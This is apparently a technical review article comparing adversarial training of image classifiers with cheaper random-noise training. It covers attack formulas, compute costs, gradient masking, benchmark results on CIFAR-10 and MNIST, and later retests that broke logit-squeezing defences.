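# Training on random input perturbations as a cheap substitute for adversarial training

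## Adversarial training, its cost and the random alternative

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. At each training step, the developer runs an attack on the current model to find a change to the input that raises the model's error, then trains on the changed input. It is the most widely studied defence of its kind, but it takes a lot of computation, because a strong attack has many steps and each needs a large part of the computation of an ordinary training step. Random-perturbation training is a proposed alternative that needs less computation. The developer adds random noise to the inputs, runs no attack, and otherwise trains as usual. Whether the noise gives any of the same protection has to be tested, and the result depends heavily on how hard the tester attacks the finished model.

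An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled a photograph by shifting every pixel by 0.007. That is about one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, which is too small for a person to see.

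The definition of an adversarial example has to limit the change to the input, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, allow any perturbation $\delta$ of an input $x$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ that leaves every pixel value between 0 and 1. The usual choice is $p = \infty$, which lets all pixels change at once, each by at most $\epsilon$. With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay the same. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 per pixel. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is meaningful only when the budget and the attack are specified.

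Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights or gradients, and must either query the model and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope they also fool the target model (a transfer attack).

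### Two attacks that follow the gradient

Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, for a model with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker takes the derivative with respect to the input instead. This attack gradient contains one number per pixel, and its sign shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the full budget:

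$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

For a linear classifier this is exactly the most damaging change within the budget. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the loss curves, and a direction that looks bad at $x$ may no longer be bad a distance $\epsilon$ away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curvature by taking smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient after each:

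$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here Proj maps the result back into the budget, which for a per-pixel budget means clipping. The attack normally starts from a random point within the budget. PGD-n is the attack with n steps. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trains with ten steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255.

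To test how well PGD finds the worst point, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers, and the loss typically levelled off after a small number of steps. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that PGD never reaches.

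### The worst case and the average

With an attack in hand, adversarial training becomes an optimisation problem with two layers, which Mądry's group wrote as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD or FGSM. They rerun the attack as the weights change, because an adversarial example found for earlier weights may not fool the current model.

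Random-perturbation training replaces the maximum with an average over noise:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{\delta} \left[ L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where each component of $\delta$ comes, say, from a uniform distribution between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Other noise distributions are possible, and some of them can exceed the budget.

The average loss over a set of perturbations can never exceed the maximum loss over the same set. Goodfellow et al. therefore described adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise. A model with a low average loss may still have a very high worst-case loss, however, if the bad perturbations are rare enough that random draws miss them, and they can be very rare in a space with one dimension per pixel value.

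The same paper includes an early test of the random alternative as a control experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack maxout networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, and the adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. A network trained with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2%, and one trained with uniform noise misclassified 90.4%, which is no better than ordinary training.

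The 17.9% figure makes adversarial training look somewhat better than it is, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. The finding that noise failed is more reliable, because a model that a weak attack already breaks would only do worse against a stronger one. But both results come from one small kind of network on one easy dataset, so they don't show whether noise would work better with other types of noise, data or models.

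The random objective also comes in two versions. With fresh perturbations, the program draws new noise each time it uses an example, so that over a long run the training approaches the average in the formula. With fixed perturbations, the developer draws K noise vectors for each training example once, before training, and reuses them in every epoch (one epoch is one run through the training set). The objective is then a finite sum over N examples:

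$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_{i,k}, y_i)$$

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so ten fixed noisy copies cover only ten points in a 3,072-dimensional box. A large network can also memorise those ten points, which is difficult with fresh noise. Fixed copies are convenient because the developer prepares the enlarged dataset once and does not have to change the training program.

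### Counting passes

The number of forward-backward passes is a rough measure of training compute. The forward half of a pass computes the loss on an input, and the backward half computes derivatives of that loss. An ordinary training step needs one pass, and adversarial training adds one more for each step of the gradient attack.

| Training method | Passes per original example and epoch |
|---|---|
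| Standard training | 1 |
| Fresh random noise | 1 |
| FGSM training | 2 |
| PGD-n training | n + 1 (11 for PGD-10) |
| K fixed noisy copies | K (K + 1 if the clean input stays in) |

The table counts an attack pass and a training pass as equal, which slightly overstates the compute adversarial training needs relative to standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues counted more finely, in units of one forward pass. A standard training step takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, which computes derivatives for both the weights and the signals between layers. An attack step takes only about 2, since it needs no weight derivatives. Their own recipe uses PGD-10 with TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy on clean and attacked inputs. It takes 20 units for the ten attack steps, 1 for a clean forward pass that the attack needs, and 6 for the final loss and its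 derivatives. The total is 27 units, or 9 times the compute of standard training, rather than the 11 times given by the table's method.

By the same arithmetic, plain PGD-10 training, without TRADES, takes 23 units, and FGSM training takes 5, less than twice the standard amount. Unlike an attack step, each fixed noisy copy needs a full training step with weight derivatives, so ten copies take 30 units per original image and epoch, more than plain PGD-10 training. Fresh noise adds almost no computation. Ten fixed copies keep computation low only if the tenfold number of weight updates lets the developer stop after far fewer epochs. One epoch on ten fixed copies takes as much computation as ten epochs with fresh noise, after which the developer could keep drawing new noise.

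These comparisons count operations rather than measuring running time. The steps of a PGD attack must run one after another, while a graphics processor with enough memory can process several noisy copies in parallel. On a small device, memory and data loading may affect running time as much as arithmetic does.

### Gradient masking

Comparing how much compute the methods need makes sense only if their robustness figures are right, and past results in this field give good reason to doubt such figures. The main cause of error is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are a poor guide for attacks, so the model looks robust although adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. A rounding operation inside the model can cause it, because the operation's derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. Extreme confidence can also cause it, because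 when a network gives its answer a probability of almost exactly 1, the loss is so flat that the computed gradient may round to zero. In other models, the loss surface is so jagged that the gradient at the starting point is no guide to the loss a short distance away.

Adversarial training can also produce a network with no robustness to strong attacks if the training attack is weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 12/255 classified 80.23% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under strong attack. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, saw the same collapse begin at the ninth epoch of a run that used FGSM from a random starting point at 16/255. A developer who tested such a network only with FGSM could easily conclude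 that it was robust.

If a published table shows a model scoring higher under PGD than under FGSM, something is wrong with the gradients or the attack, because PGD has the same budget and uses more information, so it should do at least as much damage. White-box attacks should likewise do more damage than black-box ones, since the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model follows this order, with 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and 64% under black-box transfer attacks. The adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 slightly reverses it, with 17.9% error under direct FGSM and 19.6% on adversarial examples built against the network without adversarial training. One-step training would explain the reversal.

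Robust accuracy that keeps falling as the tester adds attack steps is also suspicious. Mądry and colleagues found that the attacker's loss levels off quickly, so accuracy that is still falling at 50 or 100 steps suggests that the attack has not finished and that the accuracy measured after 10 steps was too high. A poor step size can cause this without gradient masking, but the published number is unreliable either way.

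Testers can automate such checks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the convergence measure FOSC flagged 11 of 12 configurations with known masking. With only 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 64% to 100%, so a clean result is at best weak evidence that a model has no masking. Noise-trained models need these checks more than most because their training uses no attacks, and the evaluator's attack is often the first one run on them.

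### AutoAttack and the CIFAR-10 record

Authors used to choose their own attacks, step sizes and numbers of steps, which made it easy to test a defence too weakly without meaning to. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of that choice. It runs four attacks without hand-set parameters, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists them as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack. The two APGD attacks are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. APGD-DLR maximises a ratio of differences between the model's output scores, whose gradient does not vanish when the model is overconfident. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Square Attack alters square patches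 of the image at random and keeps the alterations that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it.

The late-2020 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers that uses AutoAttack, shows why a common check is needed. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, all with clean accuracy between 89% and 94%, scored 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% on CIFAR-10. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, notes that AutoAttack had improved on almost all of the original evaluations in a large-scale study.

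Long PGD attacks can also overestimate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% robust accuracy for one training method under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the same budget. The gap can be smaller, and Bartoldson's group puts it at about one point for their models when PGD takes 40 steps on a better-chosen loss. A PGD figure in an older paper could therefore be nearly right or nine points too high, and the paper may not include enough information to tell which.

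AutoAttack does not prove robustness either. Any attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a fixed set of attacks encourages defences that happen to defeat that set. For this reason, RobustBench restricts the models it accepts and welcomes adaptive attacks, which testers design against a specific defence.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 track at 8/255, none later than 2024. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. On average, the models' clean accuracy is 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar architecture.

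The 75.28% comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who took the trained 73.71% model from Bartoldson's group and added an operation before its activation functions. The operation replaces any internal value close to its average with that average, so no gradient passes through there, which raises a serious concern about gradient masking. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, and 73.71% is the safer measure of what training alone has achieved.

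Reaching that level took a network far bigger than most and 500 million training samples, nearly all synthetic. For comparison, the late-2020 leaderboard lists 0.00% for a standard network, 43.21% for a small network trained with a fast one-step attack, 44.04% for the PGD-trained model of Mądry's group and 65.87% for the top-ranked model at the time.

The highest achievable robust accuracy is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at about 90%, because some of the images no longer looked like their labels. The study is tiny, but their projections for ever larger models level off at about the same accuracy. A paper that claims more than 75% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 probably used a weak attack, since no model on the leaderboard scores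 that high.

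## Why an average direction is not the worst direction

In the 2014 control experiment on handwritten digits, networks trained on inputs with random noise added misclassified adversarial examples almost as often as an ordinary network did. This is mostly because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is close to perpendicular to the direction that increases the model's loss most. The mismatch between the two directions is easy to calculate for a linear classifier.

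### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

Take a classifier that computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ from the $d = 3{,}072$ numbers of a CIFAR-10 image and picks one of two classes by the sign of the score. Suppose all the weights have the same size $c$, some positive and some negative. FGSM moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, so all the contributions add up:

$$|\Delta s_{\text{FGSM}}| = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, d\, c$$

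Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has a variance of $\epsilon^2/3$ per pixel. Its contributions to the score have random signs and mostly cancel. The score then moves with a standard deviation of

$$\mathrm{sd}(\Delta s_{\text{noise}}) = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{3}} \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \epsilon\, c\, \sqrt{d/3}$$

The first quantity is $\sqrt{3d}$ times the second, or 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image. With weights of $\pm 1$ and the usual budget of 8/255, FGSM moves the score by 96.4 and noise typically moves it by about 1. The cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.018, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

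Drawing more noise hardly helps, because no training run will ever include a draw that achieves even half of FGSM's effect. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, the chance that a single draw does so is at most $e^{-d/8} = e^{-384}$, or less than 1 in $10^{166}$.

Noise is least effective when all the weights are equal. In general the ratio is $\sqrt{3}\,\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which falls to $\sqrt{3}$ when only one input has nonzero weight. With ten equally weighted inputs the ratio is only about 5.5, so random noise is much more likely to produce harmful changes in data with few features than in images.

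If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change per pixel, the ratio no longer depends on the weights and is $\sqrt{d}$, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. This square-root law is older than most experiments on noise training. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations are clearly distinct properties of a classifier. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) credits *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) with extending the law from linear classifiers to more general ones. The 2018 paper also derived bounds for several kinds of noise, and these accurately predicted the robustness of deep image classifiers to that noise. The linear example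 is therefore a reasonable guide to real networks, though the factor of 96 is specific to that example.

### What each kind of training penalises

The same gap appears in the losses that the two methods minimise. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $g$ is the attack gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Now average over noise whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The term $g \cdot \delta$ averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point up the gradient as down it. Only the curvature term survives:

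$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[L(x+\delta)\right] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the trace, is the sum of the curvatures along all the pixel directions. For uniform noise the added term equals $\frac{\epsilon^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. An attacker, by contrast, chooses the sign of every component of $\delta$ and keeps the first-order term:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\, \|g\|_1$$

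Adversarial training therefore penalises the slope of the loss directly, in proportion to $\epsilon$. Noise training penalises curvature, in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. (With a few fixed noisy copies per image, the draws don't cancel exactly and a small first-order term remains, but it points in a random direction.)

Noise training can still flatten the loss, because curvature and slope are related. In the linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Then

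$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = p\,(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2$$

so the curvature penalty pushes the weights towards zero, and smaller weights also give an attacker less to work with. Something similar happens in networks whose activation functions consist of straight pieces. Their output scores are linear in the input except at the joints, so away from the joints all the curvature comes from turning scores into probabilities, and the penalty again falls on the squared gradients of the scores.

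The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero whenever the model is confident, and large networks become confident on nearly all their training images. Suppose the classifier gives an image a score of 4 in favour of the correct class, which corresponds to a probability of 98.2%, and its weights are scaled so that the noise changes the score with a standard deviation of 0.1. The clean loss is 0.0182, and averaging over the noise raises it by about 0.00009, or half a percent. FGSM at the same budget lowers the score by 9.6, to −5.6, and raises the loss to 5.6, about 300 times the clean value. The half-percent increase from noise is too small to change the weights much during training.

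The first-order formula for the attack predicts a loss of 0.19 here, which is far too low because the slope is shallow at the clean image and steepens toward the decision boundary. The two expansions give a fair comparison of the methods for very small budgets, but they understate the attacker's advantage at realistic budgets.

### Equal budgets in practice

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, includes a direct test of noise at the attacker's own budget. It compares ordinary training, training on uniform noise, PGD training and a method called probabilistically robust learning. This last method also draws random perturbations and computes no attack gradients, but it concentrates the training on the draws with the highest loss. The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows, in percent:

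| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in uniform noise | Images robust to 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Uniform noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |

Training on uniform noise did not improve accuracy under attack. The result was similar on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, where accuracy was 2.08% after noise training, 2.72% after ordinary training and 44.89% after PGD training. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, noise training raised accuracy under PGD from 0.01% to 5.23%, while PGD training raised it to 94.45%.

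The uniform-noise row is a little odd because training on noise didn't improve accuracy in noise, so this baseline may understate the benefit of training on noise. But the probabilistically robust network clearly learned to handle noise, and it had 93.77% accuracy in noise but only 0.71% under PGD. For 88.55% of the test images, it classified at least 99% of the random perturbations correctly, yet an attacker could nearly always find a perturbation that it misclassified.

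Robey presents the tolerance for rare failures as an advantage. To support this, he proves that in a two-class problem with normally distributed data, a linear classifier can resist all but a fixed share of the perturbations, however small the share, with extra error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The extra error from resisting every perturbation does not shrink. The ten-point drop in clean accuracy in the table suggests that adversarial training gives up a lot of accuracy to resist the last few perturbations. That trade-off is probably not worthwhile for a camera with a noisy sensor. Against an attacker, however, the rare perturbations matter most, because the attacker does not draw at random.

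### Larger noise and the nearest error

Noise larger than the attacker's budget may still help. The curvature penalty grows with the variance, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 per pixel carries a penalty about 69 times that of uniform noise at 8/255. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes the best theoretical case for such noise. It argues that errors under random noise and adversarial examples result from the same fault.

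Their argument starts from a linear classifier. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma \|w\|_2$, and an error occurs when the movement exceeds the distance to the boundary. The error rate in noise, $\mu$, therefore fixes the Euclidean distance $D$ from the clean image to its nearest error:

$$D = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

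where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The typical noisy image is much farther from the clean one, at $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or 5.54 for CIFAR-10. A model that fails on one in a hundred random changes of length 5.54 must also fail on some change less than a twentieth as long.

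Ford and colleagues then checked the formula on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lay close to the linear prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on Gaussian noise. Noise training and adversarial training each increased the noise level that the networks could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had more effect on the tolerable noise level, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. In their standard PGD tests, Gaussian noise training gave a moderate gain and adversarial training gave a larger one.

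So training on large noise can push the decision boundary outwards, and the formula gives an idea of how far. The next table applies it at $\sigma = 0.15$, and the last column converts the distance into a per-pixel change for the equal-weight classifier.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Per-pixel change that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.19 | 0.9/255 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.35 | 1.6/255 |
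| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56 | 2.6/255 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 3.3/255 |
| about 2 in $10^{31}$ | 1.74 | 8/255 |

Each hundredfold cut in the error rate adds less distance than the one before. To withstand a perturbation of 8/255, the linear classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{30}$, which is too rare to train or test for by sampling. Small budgets of 1/255 or 2/255 look much more attainable. The alternative is to raise $\sigma$, but to move the score as far as FGSM does at 8/255, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74 on a brightness scale that runs only from 0 to 1.

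Real networks fall well short of such error rates. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.15$, it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. An ordinarily trained network scores 95% on clean test images. Too few noise draws can't explain the gap between training and test accuracy, since the program drew fresh noise for each image in every batch over 200 epochs. The network learned to resist noise around its training images, but much of this resistance did not carry over to new ones. Low error rates in noise are therefore hard to get even by training on noise, though adversarial training has a similar problem with generalisation.

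The result also doesn't guarantee that less error in noise brings robustness. The part of the argument that holds for every model, linear or not, is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a model has error rate $\mu$ in the noise around an image, with $\mu$ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A model with many errors in noise therefore can't be robust around noisy images, but one with few errors may still have an error very close by. For a given error rate, a linear boundary gives the largest median distance.

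One of the paper's examples shows how much worse the worst direction can be than an average one. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the linear formula predicted an error at distance 0.246, based on how often noise made the network answer "miniature poodle". A PGD attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, fairly close to the prediction. An attack that could target any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

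A network can also become robust to small adversarial perturbations without becoming more robust to noise, as happened with the MNIST network that Mądry's group trained adversarially. Ford and colleagues treat it as a special case that violates their assumption that the decision boundary is nearly linear.

They also suggest using accuracy in Gaussian noise as a quick check for gradient masking, because a series of defences that other researchers had already broken did not improve it. The check is sensible for most defences but of little use for noise-trained models, which do better in noise because they trained on it, whether or not they resist attacks.

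### Choosing a better distribution

If ordinary noise wastes nearly all its draws on harmless directions, one could look for a distribution that wastes fewer. Robey asks which distribution of perturbations would make the average loss as high as possible, and so bring the average objective up to the worst-case one. Under mild conditions on the loss, the thesis derives the density

$$\lambda^{*}(\delta \mid x, y) = \left[\frac{L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \mu}{\gamma}\right]_{+}$$

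where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise, and $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are constants for each example (this $\mu$ is a loss threshold and has nothing to do with the error rate above). Perturbations with a loss below $\mu$ get no probability at all. Above the threshold, the probability is proportional to the excess loss. In Robey's words, the optimal distribution is "not Gaussian and most importantly, not isotropic", which means that it favours some directions over others. Those directions depend on the image and on the current weights.

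The constant $\gamma$ controls how spread out the distribution is, and as it shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the single worst perturbation. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) starts from a similar problem and shows that, without a regulariser to keep it spread out, the optimal distribution also collapses to a point, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. The average loss can equal the maximum only if all the probability sits where the loss is at its maximum, so a spread-out distribution can only come close unless the loss is at its maximum across a whole region. Robey's distribution stays spread out because his formulation excludes distributions concentrated on a single point.

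Sampling from the formula saves little computation because it requires knowing where the loss is high. Robey's algorithm, DALE, uses a simplified version of the density and samples from it by taking gradient steps on the input with added noise, so it is close to PGD in method and computation. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, an epoch took about 421 seconds, against 288 for PGD training and 28 for ordinary training. The best DALE setting reached 51.7% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 48.1% for PGD training. Noise aimed at high-loss inputs therefore works, but aiming it requires the gradients that random-perturbation training was meant to avoid.

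A compromise that needs less computation is to work out a good shape for the noise once and reuse it. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried this with a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. They attacked a trained network and recorded how the attacks changed the values at its second convolutional layer. They computed the covariance matrix of these changes, which describes how strongly each value varies and which values vary together. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers on clean images.

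The shape of the noise made a large difference. Under AutoPGD (the APGD of AutoAttack) with a budget of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network with fully structured noise had 54% accuracy. Noise of the same total variance gave 37% if it varied in strength between values but had no correlations, and 26% if it was equally strong everywhere. The structure can also be computed without attack gradients. A covariance computed from the network's response to images with plain Gaussian noise gave 69% at a budget of 0.04, against 72% for the attack-based covariance, and 33% against 25% at a budget of 0.18.

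Preble and colleagues found that plain Gaussian noise on the input, a simpler method than structured noise, generally protected better against weak and medium attacks, and that structured noise did better only against strong ones. Adversarial training beat structured noise, with 74% against 57% under PGD at 0.1.

These figures also reflect the effect of noise at test time, not just noise training. Preble and colleagues state that they applied Gaussian augmentation during both training and evaluation, and their description of the experiments implies the same for the noise inside the network. The network's output therefore varies slightly from run to run, and the attacker's gradient comes from a different noise draw than the final prediction. An attacker can compensate by averaging the gradient over many draws, but they don't mention doing this. Some of the measured robustness may therefore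 be gradient masking.

Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accuracy at a budget of 0.16 rose from 6% without noise to 59% with unstructured noise and 75% with structured noise. These results do not show how much of the gain came from training and how much from randomness at test time, because Square Attack compares the model's outputs before and after each trial change, and noise in the outputs disturbs those comparisons too. To separate the two effects, one would have to attack the network again, either with the noise switched off after training or with the noise on and the attack averaged over many draws.

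## Gaussian noise and softened labels in image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2020, four research groups proposed Gaussian noise as part of a defence for image classifiers that takes less compute than adversarial training. Three of them combined it with a change to the training labels or to the model's output scores. These combinations nearly matched adversarial training under standard PGD attacks, and sometimes beat it. An independent group later attacked one of the combinations with a better-tuned PGD and reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

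### Gaussian augmentation

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat made the first proposal at IBM Research Ireland in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They argued that adversarial training protects a model against perturbations in only a few directions, usually one per training image, and can make the loss steeper in all the others. Gaussian noise covers many directions. They also expected it to make the model's confidence fall gradually with distance from a training image, which they thought uniform noise would not do.

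They claimed that the method comes at "practically no cost" because the developer trains only one model and drawing noise takes far less computation than running an attack. But their experiments used ten noisy samples per image, so each epoch takes ten or eleven training passes per image, compared with two for FGSM training.

The experiments used a small convolutional network, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, FGSM after a random first step, and three slower attacks that look for small changes: JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. In one white-box test, Zantedeschi and her co-authors strengthened FGSM until the prediction changed. The average perturbation required, relative to the length of the image vector, was 0.440 for the noise-trained network, 0.226 for the adversarially trained network and 0.202 for the undefended one.

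They also transferred attacks from an undefended residual network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM with a random first step was 71.93% after noise training, 63.25% after adversarial training and 57.22% without a defence. Under transferred DeepFool, JSMA and C&W attacks, noise training beat adversarial training by five to six points, but the undefended network did slightly better still. Under DeepFool, for example, it scored 77.76%, against 76.80% for the noise-trained network. These attacks stop at the smallest change that fools the source network, so they probably transfer badly, and the scores mostly reflect clean accuracy.

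Zantedeschi and colleagues used only FGSM for adversarial training, which can leave a network with no robustness to stronger attacks, and they reported white-box accuracies only for FGSM and its variants. Their results therefore show that noise can beat a poor version of adversarial training under mild attacks. They did not compare noise with PGD training.

### Logit squeezing and its retest

A classifier's logits are its raw output scores, one per class, before it converts them into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, mainly proposed an addition to adversarial training that pushes the logits of a clean image and its attacked version towards each other. As a control, they tried pairing the logits of two random clean images instead, usually from different classes. To their surprise, this "clean logit pairing" also gave high accuracy under PGD.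 They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tested a direct penalty on the size of the logits, which they called logit squeezing:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_k L(\theta, X_k, Y_k) + \beta\, \|z(X_k)\|_F$$

Here $X_k$ is a batch of images, $z(X_k)$ is the table of their logits, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds almost no computation. Kannan's group also added Gaussian noise to the training images, and their best results with clean logit pairing depended on this noise.

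On MNIST, under a 40-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 0.3, squeezing with noise gave 86.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, with perturbations of up to 12/255, clean logit pairing gave 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues hoped these results would lead to defences that are "essentially free".

Later that year, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with both cheap methods, including the Gaussian noise, and attacked them harder. They first searched for the best step size and number of steps for PGD, then ran it from many random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every run failed. On MNIST, their strongest attack took 200 steps of 50/255 from 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10, it took 400 steps of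 4/255 from 100 starting points. The budget on CIFAR-10 was 16/255, twice the usual one, which is why even adversarial training did badly there. Accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset and training | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
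| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

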